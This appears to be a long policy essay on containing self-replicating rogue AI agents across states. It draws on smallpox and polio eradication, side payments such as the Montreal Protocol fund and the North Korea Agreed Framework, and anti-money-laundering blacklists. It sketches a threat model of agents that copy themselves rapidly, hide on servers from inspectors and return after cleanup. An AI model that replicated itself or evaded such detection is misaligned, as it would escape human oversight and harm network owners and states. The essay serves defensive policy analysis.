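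These categories overlap. A government may be willing to act while one of its provinces is not, or it may lack the power to move against companies that profit from the agents. Outsiders will also find it difficult to tell which kind of state they are dealing with, since a profiting or hostile government has reason to claim that it can't find the copies. One way to find out is to offer technicians who would find and remove the copies. An unable government should usually accept, while one that wants to keep the agents would need an excuse to refuse. But a government might also refuse because foreign technicians inside its networks could spy.

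## What do smallpox and polio show about helping states that cannot act?

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated. The campaign relied on outside help for states that wanted to eliminate the disease but couldn't do it alone. Polio campaigners have offered similar help since 1988 but still haven't eradicated the disease, partly because some authorities and families have refused the vaccine. The two campaigns suggest that outsiders can succeed by building a state's capacity when that is the main thing it lacks, but that this may not be enough when people refuse to cooperate.

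### A cheap campaign that nearly ran out of money

WHO's member states voted in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but they set aside no special funds. Until 1966, WHO had at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field working specifically on the disease, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the campaign. About 30 countries stopped transmission in those years anyway. But 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching smallpox, in 31 countries and territories with a combined population of more than a billion.

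In 1966 WHO's members agreed to start an intensified smallpox eradication programme the following January, with $2.4 million a year from WHO's regular budget. This was about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, and Barrett reports that the funding passed by only two votes. During the first seven years, cash donations totalled less than $200,000 a year. Most donors gave vaccine instead.

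Some delegates had doubted that WHO could spend even $2.4 million, and early spending gave some support to their doubts. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, records that WHO's South-East Asia region spent only about $295,000 of the $815,000 set aside for it in 1967. Officials couldn't commit the money until countries had drawn up plans and lists of equipment, and vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive. States with the least capacity may also be the least able to use help quickly.

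By 1969 the problem was a shortage of money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox, the campaign's director, D. A. Henderson, wrote that he couldn't pay for the work there beyond April or May. His staff had estimated that they would need $1.56 million that year on top of WHO's regular budget, but they had $345,000.

The last naturally occurring smallpox outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977, 10 years, 9 months and 26 days after the intensified programme began. International aid reached about $98 million by 1979, twice the original forecast, and the countries where the disease was endemic spent about $200 million of their own.

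Donors had good reason to give more. The US saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating its own people. At a discount rate of 3%, Barrett values that saving at about $5 billion, or 50 times the international bill. He suggests that the US held back because it hoped others would contribute and thought they ought to, and because no group at home lobbied hard for eradication. Sweden and other donors eventually filled the gap. A state with much to lose from rogue agents might be just as slow to pay for containment abroad.

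### Why the benefit-cost ratio ranges from 90 to over 400

Barrett's 2003 draft puts the ratio of benefits to costs for smallpox eradication at about 90:1, while Barrett's 2007 paper puts it at more than 400:1. The ratio depends heavily on which costs to count and how much weight to give to future savings:

ratio = (yearly saving / discount rate) / cost of the campaign

His 2004 article uses a yearly saving of $1.35 billion, a discount rate of 3% and a cost of $100 million, roughly the amount of international aid. The result is 450:1, in line with the 2007 figure. The 2003 draft gives no calculation, but the same saving with a discount rate of 5% and a cost of $300 million, which includes what the endemic countries spent, would produce exactly 90:1.

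Miller, Barrett and Henderson, in *Control and Eradication*, calculated the ratio both ways, using a slightly higher estimate of the yearly saving:

| Calculation | Yearly saving | Discount rate | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett 2003 (likely inputs) | $1.35 billion | 5% | $300 million | 90:1 |
| Barrett 2004 | $1.35 billion | 3% | $100 million | 450:1 |
| Miller and colleagues, all spending | $1.42 billion | 3% | $298 million | 159:1 |
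| Miller and colleagues, aid only | $1.42 billion | 3% | $98 million | 483:1 |

Counting only the aid makes sense if the endemic countries would have spent their $200 million on controlling smallpox anyway. Otherwise the full cost is the better measure. Eradication was an outstanding investment by either measure.

However, these ratios describe a campaign that succeeded. WHO's earlier attempt to eradicate malaria cost more than $2 billion and failed. If a donor had paid for both campaigns and gained nothing from the malaria one, the combined ratio would have been about 21:1. The ratios also depend on the savings lasting forever, which is unlikely when containing rogue agents. If smallpox had come back worldwide every five years on average, undoing all the work, the ratio of 159:1 would also have fallen to about 21:1.

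### What the outside help did

India is the clearest example of a state that wanted to eliminate a disease and still failed. It decided to start a smallpox programme one month after the 1959 vote. By one estimate, it stood to gain about $150 million a year from eradication, while the campaign cost about $17 million a year. The attempt failed mainly for administrative reasons. Indian planners also had to deal with emergencies and other health programmes, so the incentive was somewhat weaker than the figures suggest.

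Many countries had enough vaccinators but too few supervisors. Governments were usually willing to hire hundreds or thousands more vaccinators, but reluctant to add even a few senior staff. In one of the largest countries, the national directorate consisted of a single professional until 1972. WHO increased its own smallpox staff from about 50 in 1967 to more than 100. The most useful advisers worked in the field alongside local officials, and WHO encouraged those who rarely travelled outside the capital to leave the programme.

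Small amounts of flexible money also made a large difference. In western and central Africa, governments paid their workers' salaries and the US paid for almost everything else, but US policy did not allow spending on petrol, vehicle repairs or travel allowances. WHO covered those costs, and without its money the vaccinators would have had no fuel for their vehicles.

The campaign's methods changed too. According to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019), a review of 118 publications on smallpox, WHO first advised countries to vaccinate at least 80% of their people, and later 100%. It then told them to focus on finding cases and vaccinating where the disease was spreading. Health workers isolated each patient and vaccinated the people around them, an approach often called ring vaccination. This can stop an outbreak without reaching the critical share in Barrett's model,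 because the vaccine goes to the people most likely to catch the disease next.

Ring vaccination suited smallpox unusually well. The disease spread slowly, one dose of vaccine protected people for years, and anyone who could infect others had a rash that villagers recognised. The western and central African programme covered 21 countries, including some of the world's poorest, and 17 of them were free of smallpox within two years.

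A country that eliminated smallpox could be reinfected while its neighbours still had the disease. Travellers from South Africa brought smallpox to Botswana in 1972 and caused an epidemic, and refugees returning after the civil war reinfected Bangladesh in the same year. Special campaigns had cleared all the reinfected countries except Bangladesh by late 1973. A state that removes its rogue agents would likewise need to keep its response team for as long as copies can arrive from abroad. Governments may be reluctant to pay for this, since many quickly moved staff and money from smallpox to other diseases once they had no more cases.

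It is hard to say how much of the success was due to outside help. The intensified programme also supplied a better vaccine and a simple two-pronged needle, which greatly reduced smallpox even in countries with poorly run programmes. China eliminated the disease without international help. The main evidence for capacity building comes from countries such as India, which had the vaccine and the incentive for years but succeeded only after outsiders helped improve the organisation and strategy.

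### Why polio has been harder

When WHO's members voted to eradicate polio in 1988, the disease was endemic in 125 countries and paralysed about 1,000 children a day. By 2003 it was endemic in six countries and paralysed fewer than four a day. Planners had expected the work to take 12 years, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*. It has now gone on for 38, and the missed deadlines and extra costs have made donors wary of a similar campaign against measles.

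Polio is harder to find than smallpox because many infected people have no symptoms. In 2004, health workers found polio in Sudan, more than three years after the last reported case. Laboratory tests showed that one type of the virus had been circulating for over three years and another for nearly five, although the country's surveillance had seemed entirely satisfactory throughout.

The main polio vaccine, which is given orally, can also start outbreaks. It contains a live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children excrete. This virus can immunise people around them, but it occasionally regains the ability to cause paralysis and then spreads where too few people are immune. Stopping the oral vaccine is also risky. In a WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of a worldwide halt was more than 60%.

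The clearest failure to secure consent came in 2003 and 2004 in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria. Local leaders claimed that the polio vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility, and refused to take part in a national vaccination campaign. The European Union then declined to pay for the campaign because it thought the money would be wasted. Polio spread from Nigeria to ten other African countries and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia, and became established again in several places that had been polio-free. WHO eventually persuaded Kano's leaders to rejoin, but governments had to organise extra vaccination across an area with more than 300 million people.

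Wild polio, as distinct from the vaccine-derived kind, is now endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The table combines figures from GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026), a bulletin of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, with later counts from Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) and UA.News' *Pakistan records seven cases of wild poliovirus since start of year* (2026):

| Confirmed cases | 2025 | 2026, to October |
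|---|---|---|
| Wild polio, Afghanistan | 21 | 42 |
| Wild polio, Pakistan | 31 | 7 |
| Vaccine-derived polio (type 2), DR Congo | 7 | 64 |
| Vaccine-derived polio (type 2), Central African Republic | 2 | 5 |

Pakistan's progress has coincided with a setback in Afghanistan, so the two countries' combined total has barely changed, from 52 to 49. Afghan health authorities blame the many refugees returning from Pakistan. This is plausible, because sewage samples show that the virus is still circulating in several Pakistani provinces despite the low number of cases. But returning refugees can start an outbreak only where enough people lack immunity.

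Access and trust are problems in both countries. In 2024 Afghanistan's Taliban government stopped vaccinators from going house to house, which made it harder to reach every child. Pakistan's national government supports the campaign, but in September 2026 attackers in Balochistan killed two police officers protecting a vaccination team. The CIA added to the distrust in 2011 when it used a fake hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan to search for Osama bin Laden, which gave people a real reason to suspect vaccinators.

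Donors had spent more than $3 billion on polio eradication by 2004, about ten times the full cost of the smallpox campaign before adjusting for inflation. Spending has continued since, and the charity Rotary International says it alone has now allocated more than $3 billion. *Funding squeeze tests late-stage polio fight as new pledges and campaigns accelerate*, from the news-summary site Particle News, reports a 30% cut to the initiative's budget in 2026 and a shortfall of $1.7 billion through 2029. Those figures need confirmation from a stronger source, but *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports that WHO's director-general also warned of funding gaps in early 2026.

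In 2004 Barrett expected the world to save $1.5 billion a year once countries stopped vaccinating against polio. Miller and colleagues doubted that countries could ever stop safely, and if they can't, most of that money won't be saved. Donors to a containment campaign couldn't count on such savings either, for the same reason.

### Telling a lack of capacity from a lack of consent

The same sign, continued transmission, can have different causes, and money helps with only some of them:

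| Place | Main obstacle | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1960s and 1970s | Weak management and an ineffective strategy | Supplied advisers and helped organise searches |
| Western and central Africa, from 1967 | Too little equipment and no money for running costs | Paid for both |
| Kano, 2003–04 | Refusal by local leaders | Negotiated with them |
| Pakistan, recently | Attacks and distrust in some communities | Worked with local groups to win trust |
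| Afghanistan, recently | Limits on vaccinators' access, and large movements of people | Continued the campaign within those limits |

India and Kano are the most useful comparison. India welcomed the goal, so its existing health workers could run an effective campaign once they were better managed. In Kano, extra vaccine would have been useless until local leaders allowed it. Capacity and consent can also affect each other. Pakistan's vaccination teams need police as well as nurses, because some opponents attack them, and a poorly run campaign can give parents new reasons to refuse.

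Consent can be withheld at several levels. Nigeria's national government supported polio vaccination when Kano state did not, and parents can refuse to have a child vaccinated even where every official supports it. A treaty on rogue agents would likewise bind only the national government, which would then have to compel or persuade provinces, companies and device owners to cooperate.

Offering technicians is therefore an imperfect test of whether a state is unable or unwilling to act. If a state accepts and the copies disappear, it probably lacked capacity. If it accepts and the copies stay, the technicians may be meeting local resistance, so other countries shouldn't assume that the government is acting in bad faith. Nigeria's government, for example, wasn't responsible for the rumours in Kano. Persuading a state that could remove the agents but prefers not to is a separate task and may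 require payment.

### What a state would need against rogue agents

Suppose another country reports an attack from an internet address inside a state with little experience of such incidents. A national incident-response team has to receive the report and recognise that it is urgent. The team then has to ask the network provider which machine was using the address, and find out who controls that machine.

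If the copy runs in a rented account, the team needs the cloud company's records of who opened the account and how they paid. The name may be false, but the same payment method or login pattern could lead the team to other accounts. If the copy is on a hijacked computer, the team has to find the owner, who may not know the copy is there.

The team then needs legal power to act. A company can usually close an account that breaks its rules, but an official may need a court order to enter a data centre, copy a disk or disconnect someone else's computer. The law should also let officials act at night and at weekends, and let the owner appeal afterwards.

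Forensic skill matters because deleting a copy of the agent isn't enough. Technicians should save the contents of an infected machine's memory before they switch it off, which would erase some of the evidence. They can use the saved memory to work out how the agent got in, which flaw to fix and which other machines it contacted. Checking and patching those machines would be the nearest equivalent of ring vaccination.

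These steps take time, and R depends on the total. In the earlier example, R was 0.5 when defenders took 4 days to remove a copy, so each copy produced 0.125 new ones a day. The table applies that rate to an unprepared state, using invented times for each step, and shows the effect of improving either its tracing or its law:

| Days for each step | Unprepared | Faster tracing | Faster legal authority |
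|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the copy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tracing the machine and its user | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Getting authority to act | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Removing the copy and fixing the flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| R | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

In this case, an emergency law would help more than extra forensic training because it would shorten the slowest step. In another state, the courts might be quick but nobody might be monitoring the networks. Helpers would have to find the bottleneck before choosing what to pay for, as WHO did when it found that some African programmes needed petrol more than vaccine.

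After a ransomware gang disrupted much of Costa Rica's government in 2022, the US announced $25 million in aid to strengthen the country's cyber defences, including a central security operations centre. Aid on that scale for 50 states would cost $1.25 billion, an eighth of the $10 billion that agents in one state cost the rest of the world each year in the earlier invented example. Helping other states could cost more, because Costa Rica had a willing government and a fairly well-educated workforce, and an operations centre needs salaries and new equipment every year. The sum also doesn't measure how fast the country could now remove a self-replicating agent.

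Evaluators of cyber aid should therefore measure results. Cohen notes that national smallpox programmes tended to count vaccinations, and clear targets for results later improved their focus. Counting officials trained or laws passed would repeat the early mistake. Evaluators could instead place harmless test programs on volunteers' computers and time how long the national team takes to find and remove them.

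Polio monitoring suggests another possible measure. Doctors report every child who suddenly develops limp, weak limbs, and because other conditions also cause this, a country that reports no such cases probably isn't looking hard enough. Similarly, a response team that never finds ordinary malware would be unlikely to find a rogue agent. Sudan's undetected polio shows the risk of relying on this kind of indicator, though, and an agent that deliberately hides would be harder to find than a virus.

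### Years to build capacity, hours to spread

Smallpox campaigners could take a week or two to train a local worker and several years to change a failing strategy, and still catch up with the disease. The agents in Palisade's tests copied themselves within an hour. They would probably spread more slowly outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

WHO kept an emergency reserve of vaccine and needles that it could deliver within 48 hours of a request. In that time, a population of rogue AI agents would grow to four times its size if it doubled daily, or 4,096 times if it doubled every four hours and didn't run out of vulnerable machines. Even the fastest African smallpox programmes needed months to produce results. Countries would therefore have to set up teams, pass laws and agree on emergency contacts before an outbreak, when the threat seems least pressing and money is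 hardest to raise.

Helping other states would be easier in some ways than it was with smallpox. A software company can send a patch around the world in minutes, without refrigerators or vehicles, and a specialist can help several countries in one day without travelling. If the agents need data-centre hardware, a small country may have only a few buildings to search. If they can run on household devices, the task looks more like polio vaccination, because the authorities would need millions of homes to cooperate.

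Remote help would be quickest if foreign specialists could enter a country's networks directly, but few governments would allow that without strong safeguards, and the CIA's fake vaccination drive shows why. WHO's better advisers worked beside national staff. An incident-response programme could work the same way, with foreign specialists supplying tools and advice while local officials control access and remove the copies. This requires at least a small trained local team. A state without one would have to choose, within hours, between letting foreigners into its networks and leaving the copies running.

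## Can other states pay a reluctant state to cooperate?

A state that could remove its rogue agents, but would lose by doing so, might agree if other states made up the loss. Economists call this a side payment, which can be money or another benefit given in return for cooperation. In the invented example, removal would leave the last state $1 billion worse off and save the rest of the world up to $200 billion, so there is plenty of room for a deal. The difficulty is getting the donors to share the cost and the recipient to do what it agreed to do.

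### The range of possible payments

A payment must at least cover what the state would lose by acting, and the others would pay up to what they would gain. The minimum is higher for less cooperative states. The state that profited from the agents would need $3.4 billion. The hostile state would need about $3 billion, because removal costs $2 billion and it values the damage abroad at $50 million a year more than its own losses. Even $3.4 billion is less than 2% of what the others stand to gain.

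The most that donors would pay for a state's cooperation falls if they have another way to limit the damage. Suppose that spending $1 billion a year on defences would cut their losses from $10 billion a year to $2 billion. Without a deal, they would lose $3 billion a year including the defence spending. That has a present value of $60 billion at a discount rate of 5%, so they wouldn't pay more than that.

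The risk that someone releases the agents again narrows the range from both ends:

| Average time until a new release | Least the state would accept | Most the others would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| 20 years | $1.5 billion | $100 billion |
| 5 years | $1.8 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 year | $1.95 billion | $9.5 billion |

The two sides would still have to negotiate a price within the range. If they split the gain equally, the state would receive $100.5 billion for a job that costs $2 billion. Few legislatures would approve that payment, but the state would know how much its agreement was worth to the other side.

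### Who pays

Suppose 40 states would each gain $5 billion from the reluctant state's cooperation. A state that paid the $1 billion alone would still be $4 billion ahead, so each would pay if no other state did. But it would keep the full $5 billion if another state paid. The weakest-link problem of removing the agents has therefore become a best-shot problem of funding, in which one state's payment is enough.

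In theory, according to Barrett, the money for smallpox eradication shouldn't have been vulnerable to free riding either, yet the campaign nearly ran out of it. One explanation is that theory can show that somebody should pay without showing who. Suppose that the 40 states decide separately, and that any state that volunteers has to spend the full $1 billion. Let q be the chance that a state waits. Paying and waiting are equally attractive when

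5 × (1 − q³⁹) = 4

This gives a q, each donor's probability of waiting, of about 0.96, so the chance that all 40 wait is about 19%. With only two possible donors, the same calculation gives a 4% chance that both wait. A year's delay also costs the donors ten times the bill.

If the price rose to $8 billion, no state would pay alone, and at least two would have to contribute. Sharing is the obvious solution at any price. Split equally among the 40 states, $1 billion comes to $25 million each. But a state might still refuse to contribute if it expected the other 39 to pay without it, since that would cost them only $25.6 million each.

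### What a treaty with transfers can achieve

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, worked out which treaties would be stable under the minimum rule. Their model, set out in full in their 2016 working paper of the same title, has two stages. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

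Identical states need no treaty, in line with Varian's result. If states differ and make no payments to each other, every treaty that would raise the common level is unstable, because it has to include the state with the lowest preferred level, and that state does better by leaving. If they can pay each other, there is always at least one stable treaty that raises the level and leaves every state better off than it would be without one.

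To keep a member, the transfers have to give it at least what it would get by leaving while the rest stayed. The earlier example of States A, B and C, with preferred levels of 2, 5 and 9, can illustrate this. Each state's payoff at a common level Q is

(preferred level × Q) − Q²/2

A treaty among all three would set Q at about 5.3, with these results before any transfers:

| State | Payoff in the treaty | Payoff if it left | Difference |
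|---|---|---|---|
| A (prefers 2) | −3.6 | 2.0 | −5.6 |
| B (prefers 5) | 12.4 | 12.5 | −0.1 |
| C (prefers 9) | 33.8 | 25.4 | +8.4 |

C can compensate the other two and still have 2.8 left, so the treaty is stable. B contributes nothing to the compensation, although the treaty raises its payoff from 8 to 12.4. If B left, A and C would still raise the level to 5, the level B wants.

If B and C both preferred 7, a full treaty would produce the same total gain, 16.7, but each would be tempted to let the other pay A. Keeping all three states in the treaty would take 2.1 more than that gain, so the treaty would collapse. One of B and C would still find it worthwhile to pay A on its own, which would raise the level to 4.5, and the other would benefit without paying.

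Caparrós and Finus find that large treaties are most stable when one state wants far more of the good than the rest and can compensate them all, and when no state wants far less than the others. But stable treaties often achieve little. If three states preferred levels of 4, 4 and 8, a full treaty would be stable but would add only 2.7, because the least willing states would already do a good deal without it.

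The US, which has most of the world's AI hardware, might correspond to C in a containment treaty. A haven that does almost nothing is the unfavourable outlier at the bottom, and its membership matters most. In the model, members do what they promise, which would be hard to ensure in a treaty on rogue agents.

### Holding out and staying dangerous

Bargaining gets harder when several states are each indispensable. Suppose there are five havens, each of which would cooperate for $1 billion, and eradication is still worth $200 billion to the donors. The donors could in principle get all five to cooperate for $5 billion. But once four havens have signed, the fifth can ask for almost the whole $200 billion, because the agents will survive if it refuses. Each haven therefore wants to sign last. If each held out for $50 billion, the total would be $250 billion and there would be no deal.

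Donors can reduce the reward for waiting by paying every haven according to the same published formula and bringing all the agreements into force on the same day. They can also settle for controlling the agents, since closing any one haven then helps, whatever the others do. In that case, they can make agreements with the four cheapest havens and spend the rest of the money on defences against the fifth.

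Payment also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Suppose a state finds a few dozen copies that it could delete for $5 million. If it waits a year, the agents do $50 million of damage and the cost of removal rises to $2 billion, but donors then pay it $2.5 billion, leaving it with a gain of $450 million. A bounty for each deleted copy would be worse, because the agents would keep producing copies for the state to delete.

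Donors would also struggle to check the result. Suppose inspectors examine 5,000 of a country's 100,000 servers, chosen at random. They have a 64% chance of finding at least one hidden copy if 20 servers hold them, but only a 23% chance if five do. The agents may also return within a month of a clean inspection.

A payment in stages addresses both problems. For example, donors could split $1.2 billion as follows:

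- $300 million in detection equipment and training at the start
- $500 million once inspectors have found no copies for six months
- $20 million a year for as long as the agents stay out, worth $400 million at a discount rate of 5%

The yearly part of the payment has to be larger than what the state would gain by letting the agents return. That is no problem with an indifferent state, but the profiting state in the earlier example would gain $70 million a year. The state also has to trust the donors, since it would spend $2 billion early on and wait decades for some of their payments.

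Equipment is harder to divert than cash. It can also lower the recipient's costs, and Barbieri and Malueg find that lower costs for one contributor benefit all of them. But aid in kind can bring back free riding, because it tends to turn a weakest-link problem into one that follows the sum rule, as Caparrós and Finus point out. If foreign technicians can clean a country's computers, their work replaces its own, and its government may leave the job to them. If donors instead provide access to cloud computing or advanced chips, they can withdraw it later, whereas they can't recover cash that the state has spent.

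### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol has the best record of paying states to supply a global public good. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid developing countries to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and more recently to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of those chemicals but warm the climate. The fund has granted $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

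According to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025), projects approved by May 2025 were supposed to eliminate 488,766 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, and the completed ones had already eliminated 498,605 tonnes. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals worldwide. The Fund isn't solely responsible for this, because the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

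Several of the Fund's rules address the problems above. According to NDC Partnership, a coalition that helps countries with climate plans, donor countries refill the Fund every three years, and the UN's scale of assessment determines each one's share. This spares them from negotiating over every project. The Fund's executive committee has seven members from recipient countries and seven from donors, according to IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023), so neither side can treat the money as its own.

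The committee also publishes its prices. Under its guidelines for HFCs, a factory that makes home refrigerators can receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram it stops using, and a country that uses only small amounts gets between $135,000 and $360,000 for its first 10% cut. Because these amounts are public, a country has little to gain by holding out for more. The committee refuses to fund capacity added after a cut-off date, 1 January 2020 or 1 January 2024 depending on the country, to discourage countries from building factories just to be paid for closing them. It pays in instalments, and a country must report how it used each one before receiving the next.

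The eligible costs include lost profits, compensation for workers who lose their jobs, and dismantling. Payments for these costs are true side payments, because they make up for what a country loses by cooperating. Much of the help is in kind. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, has received more than $900 million since 1993 for projects that include converting production lines to other technologies.

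Donors still give less than the treaty's experts recommend. allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* reports that the expert panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. allAfrica later reported that governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million.

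A shortage of money isn't the only constraint, however. In its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, complains that the Fund has been spending too little of its money. It also acknowledges that recipient countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, one family of ozone-depleting chemicals.

Verification has been imperfect too. Countries' reported emissions of one gas, HFC-23, don't match estimates from atmospheric monitoring. But monitoring the atmosphere at least gives outsiders a measurement that no government controls. For rogue agents, the nearest equivalent would be monitoring attacks that come out of a country, which would miss copies that weren't attacking.

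### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In 1994 North Korea promised the US that it would freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear facilities. In return it was to get two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. It would also receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Japan, South Korea and the US set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to supply the reactors and the oil.

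The donors never fully settled who would pay for the reactors, which were to cost $4.6 billion. South Korea promised 70%, or $3.2 billion, while the US made no specific commitment, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Japan pledged $1 billion, which left about $400 million without a donor. The US paid towards the oil instead. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 1997 that the State Department had expected to contribute only $20 million to $30 million a year to KEDO.

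North Korea was to repay KEDO for the reactors over 20 years without interest, so they were partly a gift. At a discount rate of 5%, equal yearly repayments would be worth about 62% of the price, which makes the gift roughly $1.7 billion.

Disputes outside the agreement also interfered with it. When North Korea tested a missile over Japan in 1998, both main contributors froze their payments in protest, as the Arms Control Association recounts. *KEDO* (2019), a University of Maryland paper on how the members worked together, lists other obstacles, including poor infrastructure and the lack of diplomatic relations between North Korea and the organisation's main members. Workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*.

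Later that year the US confronted North Korea about suspected uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the international inspectors, and KEDO suspended the oil shipments. According to the reference article *Agreed Framework*, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and declared in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons.

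Moral hazard is only part of the explanation. North Korea had reason to doubt that it would ever get the reactors, and the donors had reason to doubt that it had given up its weapons programme. The agreement still kept inspectors at the frozen facilities for about eight years.

### Which record would a payment for removing agents resemble?

| | Multilateral Fund | Agreed Framework | Removing rogue agents |
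|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 144 developing countries | One hostile state | One or a few havens |
| Sum | $4.5 billion in grants | $4.6 billion for reactors, plus oil | At least $1 billion in the example |
| Effect of one refusal | In proportion to its size | Defeats the purpose | Defeats eradication, weakens control |
| Ease of going back | Low after a factory converts | High, since a frozen reactor can restart | High, since one copy can start a new population |
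| What outsiders can check | Trade, factories and the atmosphere | Declared sites | Samples of machines and outgoing attacks |

An indifferent state would resemble most of the Fund's recipients, because it would stop objecting if cooperation cost it nothing. The cost is also fairly predictable, because the work is mainly equipment, training and staff time. Before an outbreak, donors could publish a scale of payments, set a cut-off date and share the bill by formula.

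But the Fund had an easier task than containing agents would be. Damage to the ozone layer depends roughly on the total chemicals all countries release, so one slow country did limited harm. A factory with new machinery also has little reason to return to the old chemicals, whereas a cleaned computer can be infected again within the hour. In these respects, agents are closer to North Korea's reactors. They also pose a similar risk that the recipient will clean up the sites inspectors visit and keep something elsewhere.

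With a hostile state, each side would want the other to go first. Splitting a $3 billion payment into 30 steps of $100 million would limit what either could lose by trusting the other. This works well for control, since each payment can be tied to a further reduction in the number of copies. It works less well for eradication, because a state that keeps a single working copy through the first 29 steps has collected $2.9 billion and can still let that copy replicate again.

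## Has blacklisting made states act against money laundering?

If neither help nor payment moves a state, other states can try penalizing it for refusing. Finance has the longest record of this. Since 2000 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the international rules against money laundering, has publicly named countries whose controls it considers too weak. Dozens of them have changed their laws and come off its lists. Researchers disagree about whether lost business was the reason, and there is little evidence that laundering itself has fallen.

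The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its rules to more than 200 countries and territories. The rules are 40 recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are.

### Why criminal money moves to the laxest country

Laundering money means disguising its criminal origin so that its owner can spend it. The owner can choose where to do this, so one country with lax controls may be enough. By the late 1990s the Pacific island of Nauru, with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 banks that existed only on paper. Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion left Russia through them in 1998. Strict rules in New York or Frankfurt were of limited use, because the money could arrive there as an ordinary transfer from a licensed bank.

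FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* describes the world's safeguards as "only as strong as the jurisdiction with the weakest measures", which is the minimum rule. The weaker-link rule probably fits better, because a lax country is useful to launderers only while banks elsewhere accept its transfers. Other countries can therefore partly protect themselves by refusing those transfers.

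Refusing to reform also becomes more profitable as other countries reform. Suppose criminals launder $100 billion a year through ten lax countries, which share the business equally and charge 0.5% in fees, so each earns $50 million. If nine tighten their rules and all the money moves to the tenth, it earns $500 million. In Barrett's model of disease, the last state gains less from acting because the others have already removed part of its problem. With money laundering, the last country also has more to lose, so a penalty large enough to make the first nine reform might be far too small for the tenth.

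### From evaluation to removal

FATF's first blacklist was of "non-cooperative countries and territories". FATF examined 47 places and listed 23 of them, 15 in June 2000 and eight in 2001, including Russia, Israel, the Bahamas, Nigeria and Nauru. The Bahamas and three others passed new laws and came off the list within a year. FATF asked its members to take countermeasures against only three places, Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 from the list. None had been a FATF member when it was listed, so critics complained that rich countries were judging others but not themselves.

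The present system dates from 2007, and FATF strengthened it in 2009. It begins with an evaluation by experts from other countries, and FATF's own members have to go through it too. The experts judge whether a country's laws follow each of the 40 recommendations. They also judge how well the system works in practice, measured against 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute launderers. Under the criteria that FATF sets out, a country enters its review if it:

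- falls clearly short on 20 or more recommendations
- falls clearly short on three or more of six essential ones, including those on checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions
- gets the lowest rating for effectiveness on six or more outcomes
- gets one of the two lowest ratings on nine or more outcomes, with at least two at the very bottom

A country can also enter because another government nominates it, or because it won't let its regional body publish its evaluation on time.

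After a poor evaluation, a country has a year to improve before FATF may name it publicly. If it makes too little progress, FATF draws up an action plan with the government, which must commit to it at a high political level. The country then goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list, and reports regularly on its progress.

Once a listed country has done all or nearly all of what its reform plan requires, inspectors visit to check that the reforms are under way and that the government can keep them going. FATF's members then decide by consensus whether to take the country off the list, according to the Ugandan Financial Intelligence Authority's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025).

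FATF puts more serious cases on a second list, the black list. It asks all countries to examine dealings with these states more closely and, for the worst of them, to take countermeasures such as closing their banks' branches.

### The lists in late 2026

FATF updates both lists three times a year. In June 2026, FATF's *grey list* (2026) had 22 names. FATF removed four of them in October, as the Finnish regulator reports in FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), and it added none. The black list, which FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) sets out, still has the same three countries:

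| List | Countries | What FATF asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | North Korea, Iran | Restrict banking links and business |
| Black, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Examine dealings more closely |
| Grey | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands, Yemen | Take the weaknesses into account when assessing risk |

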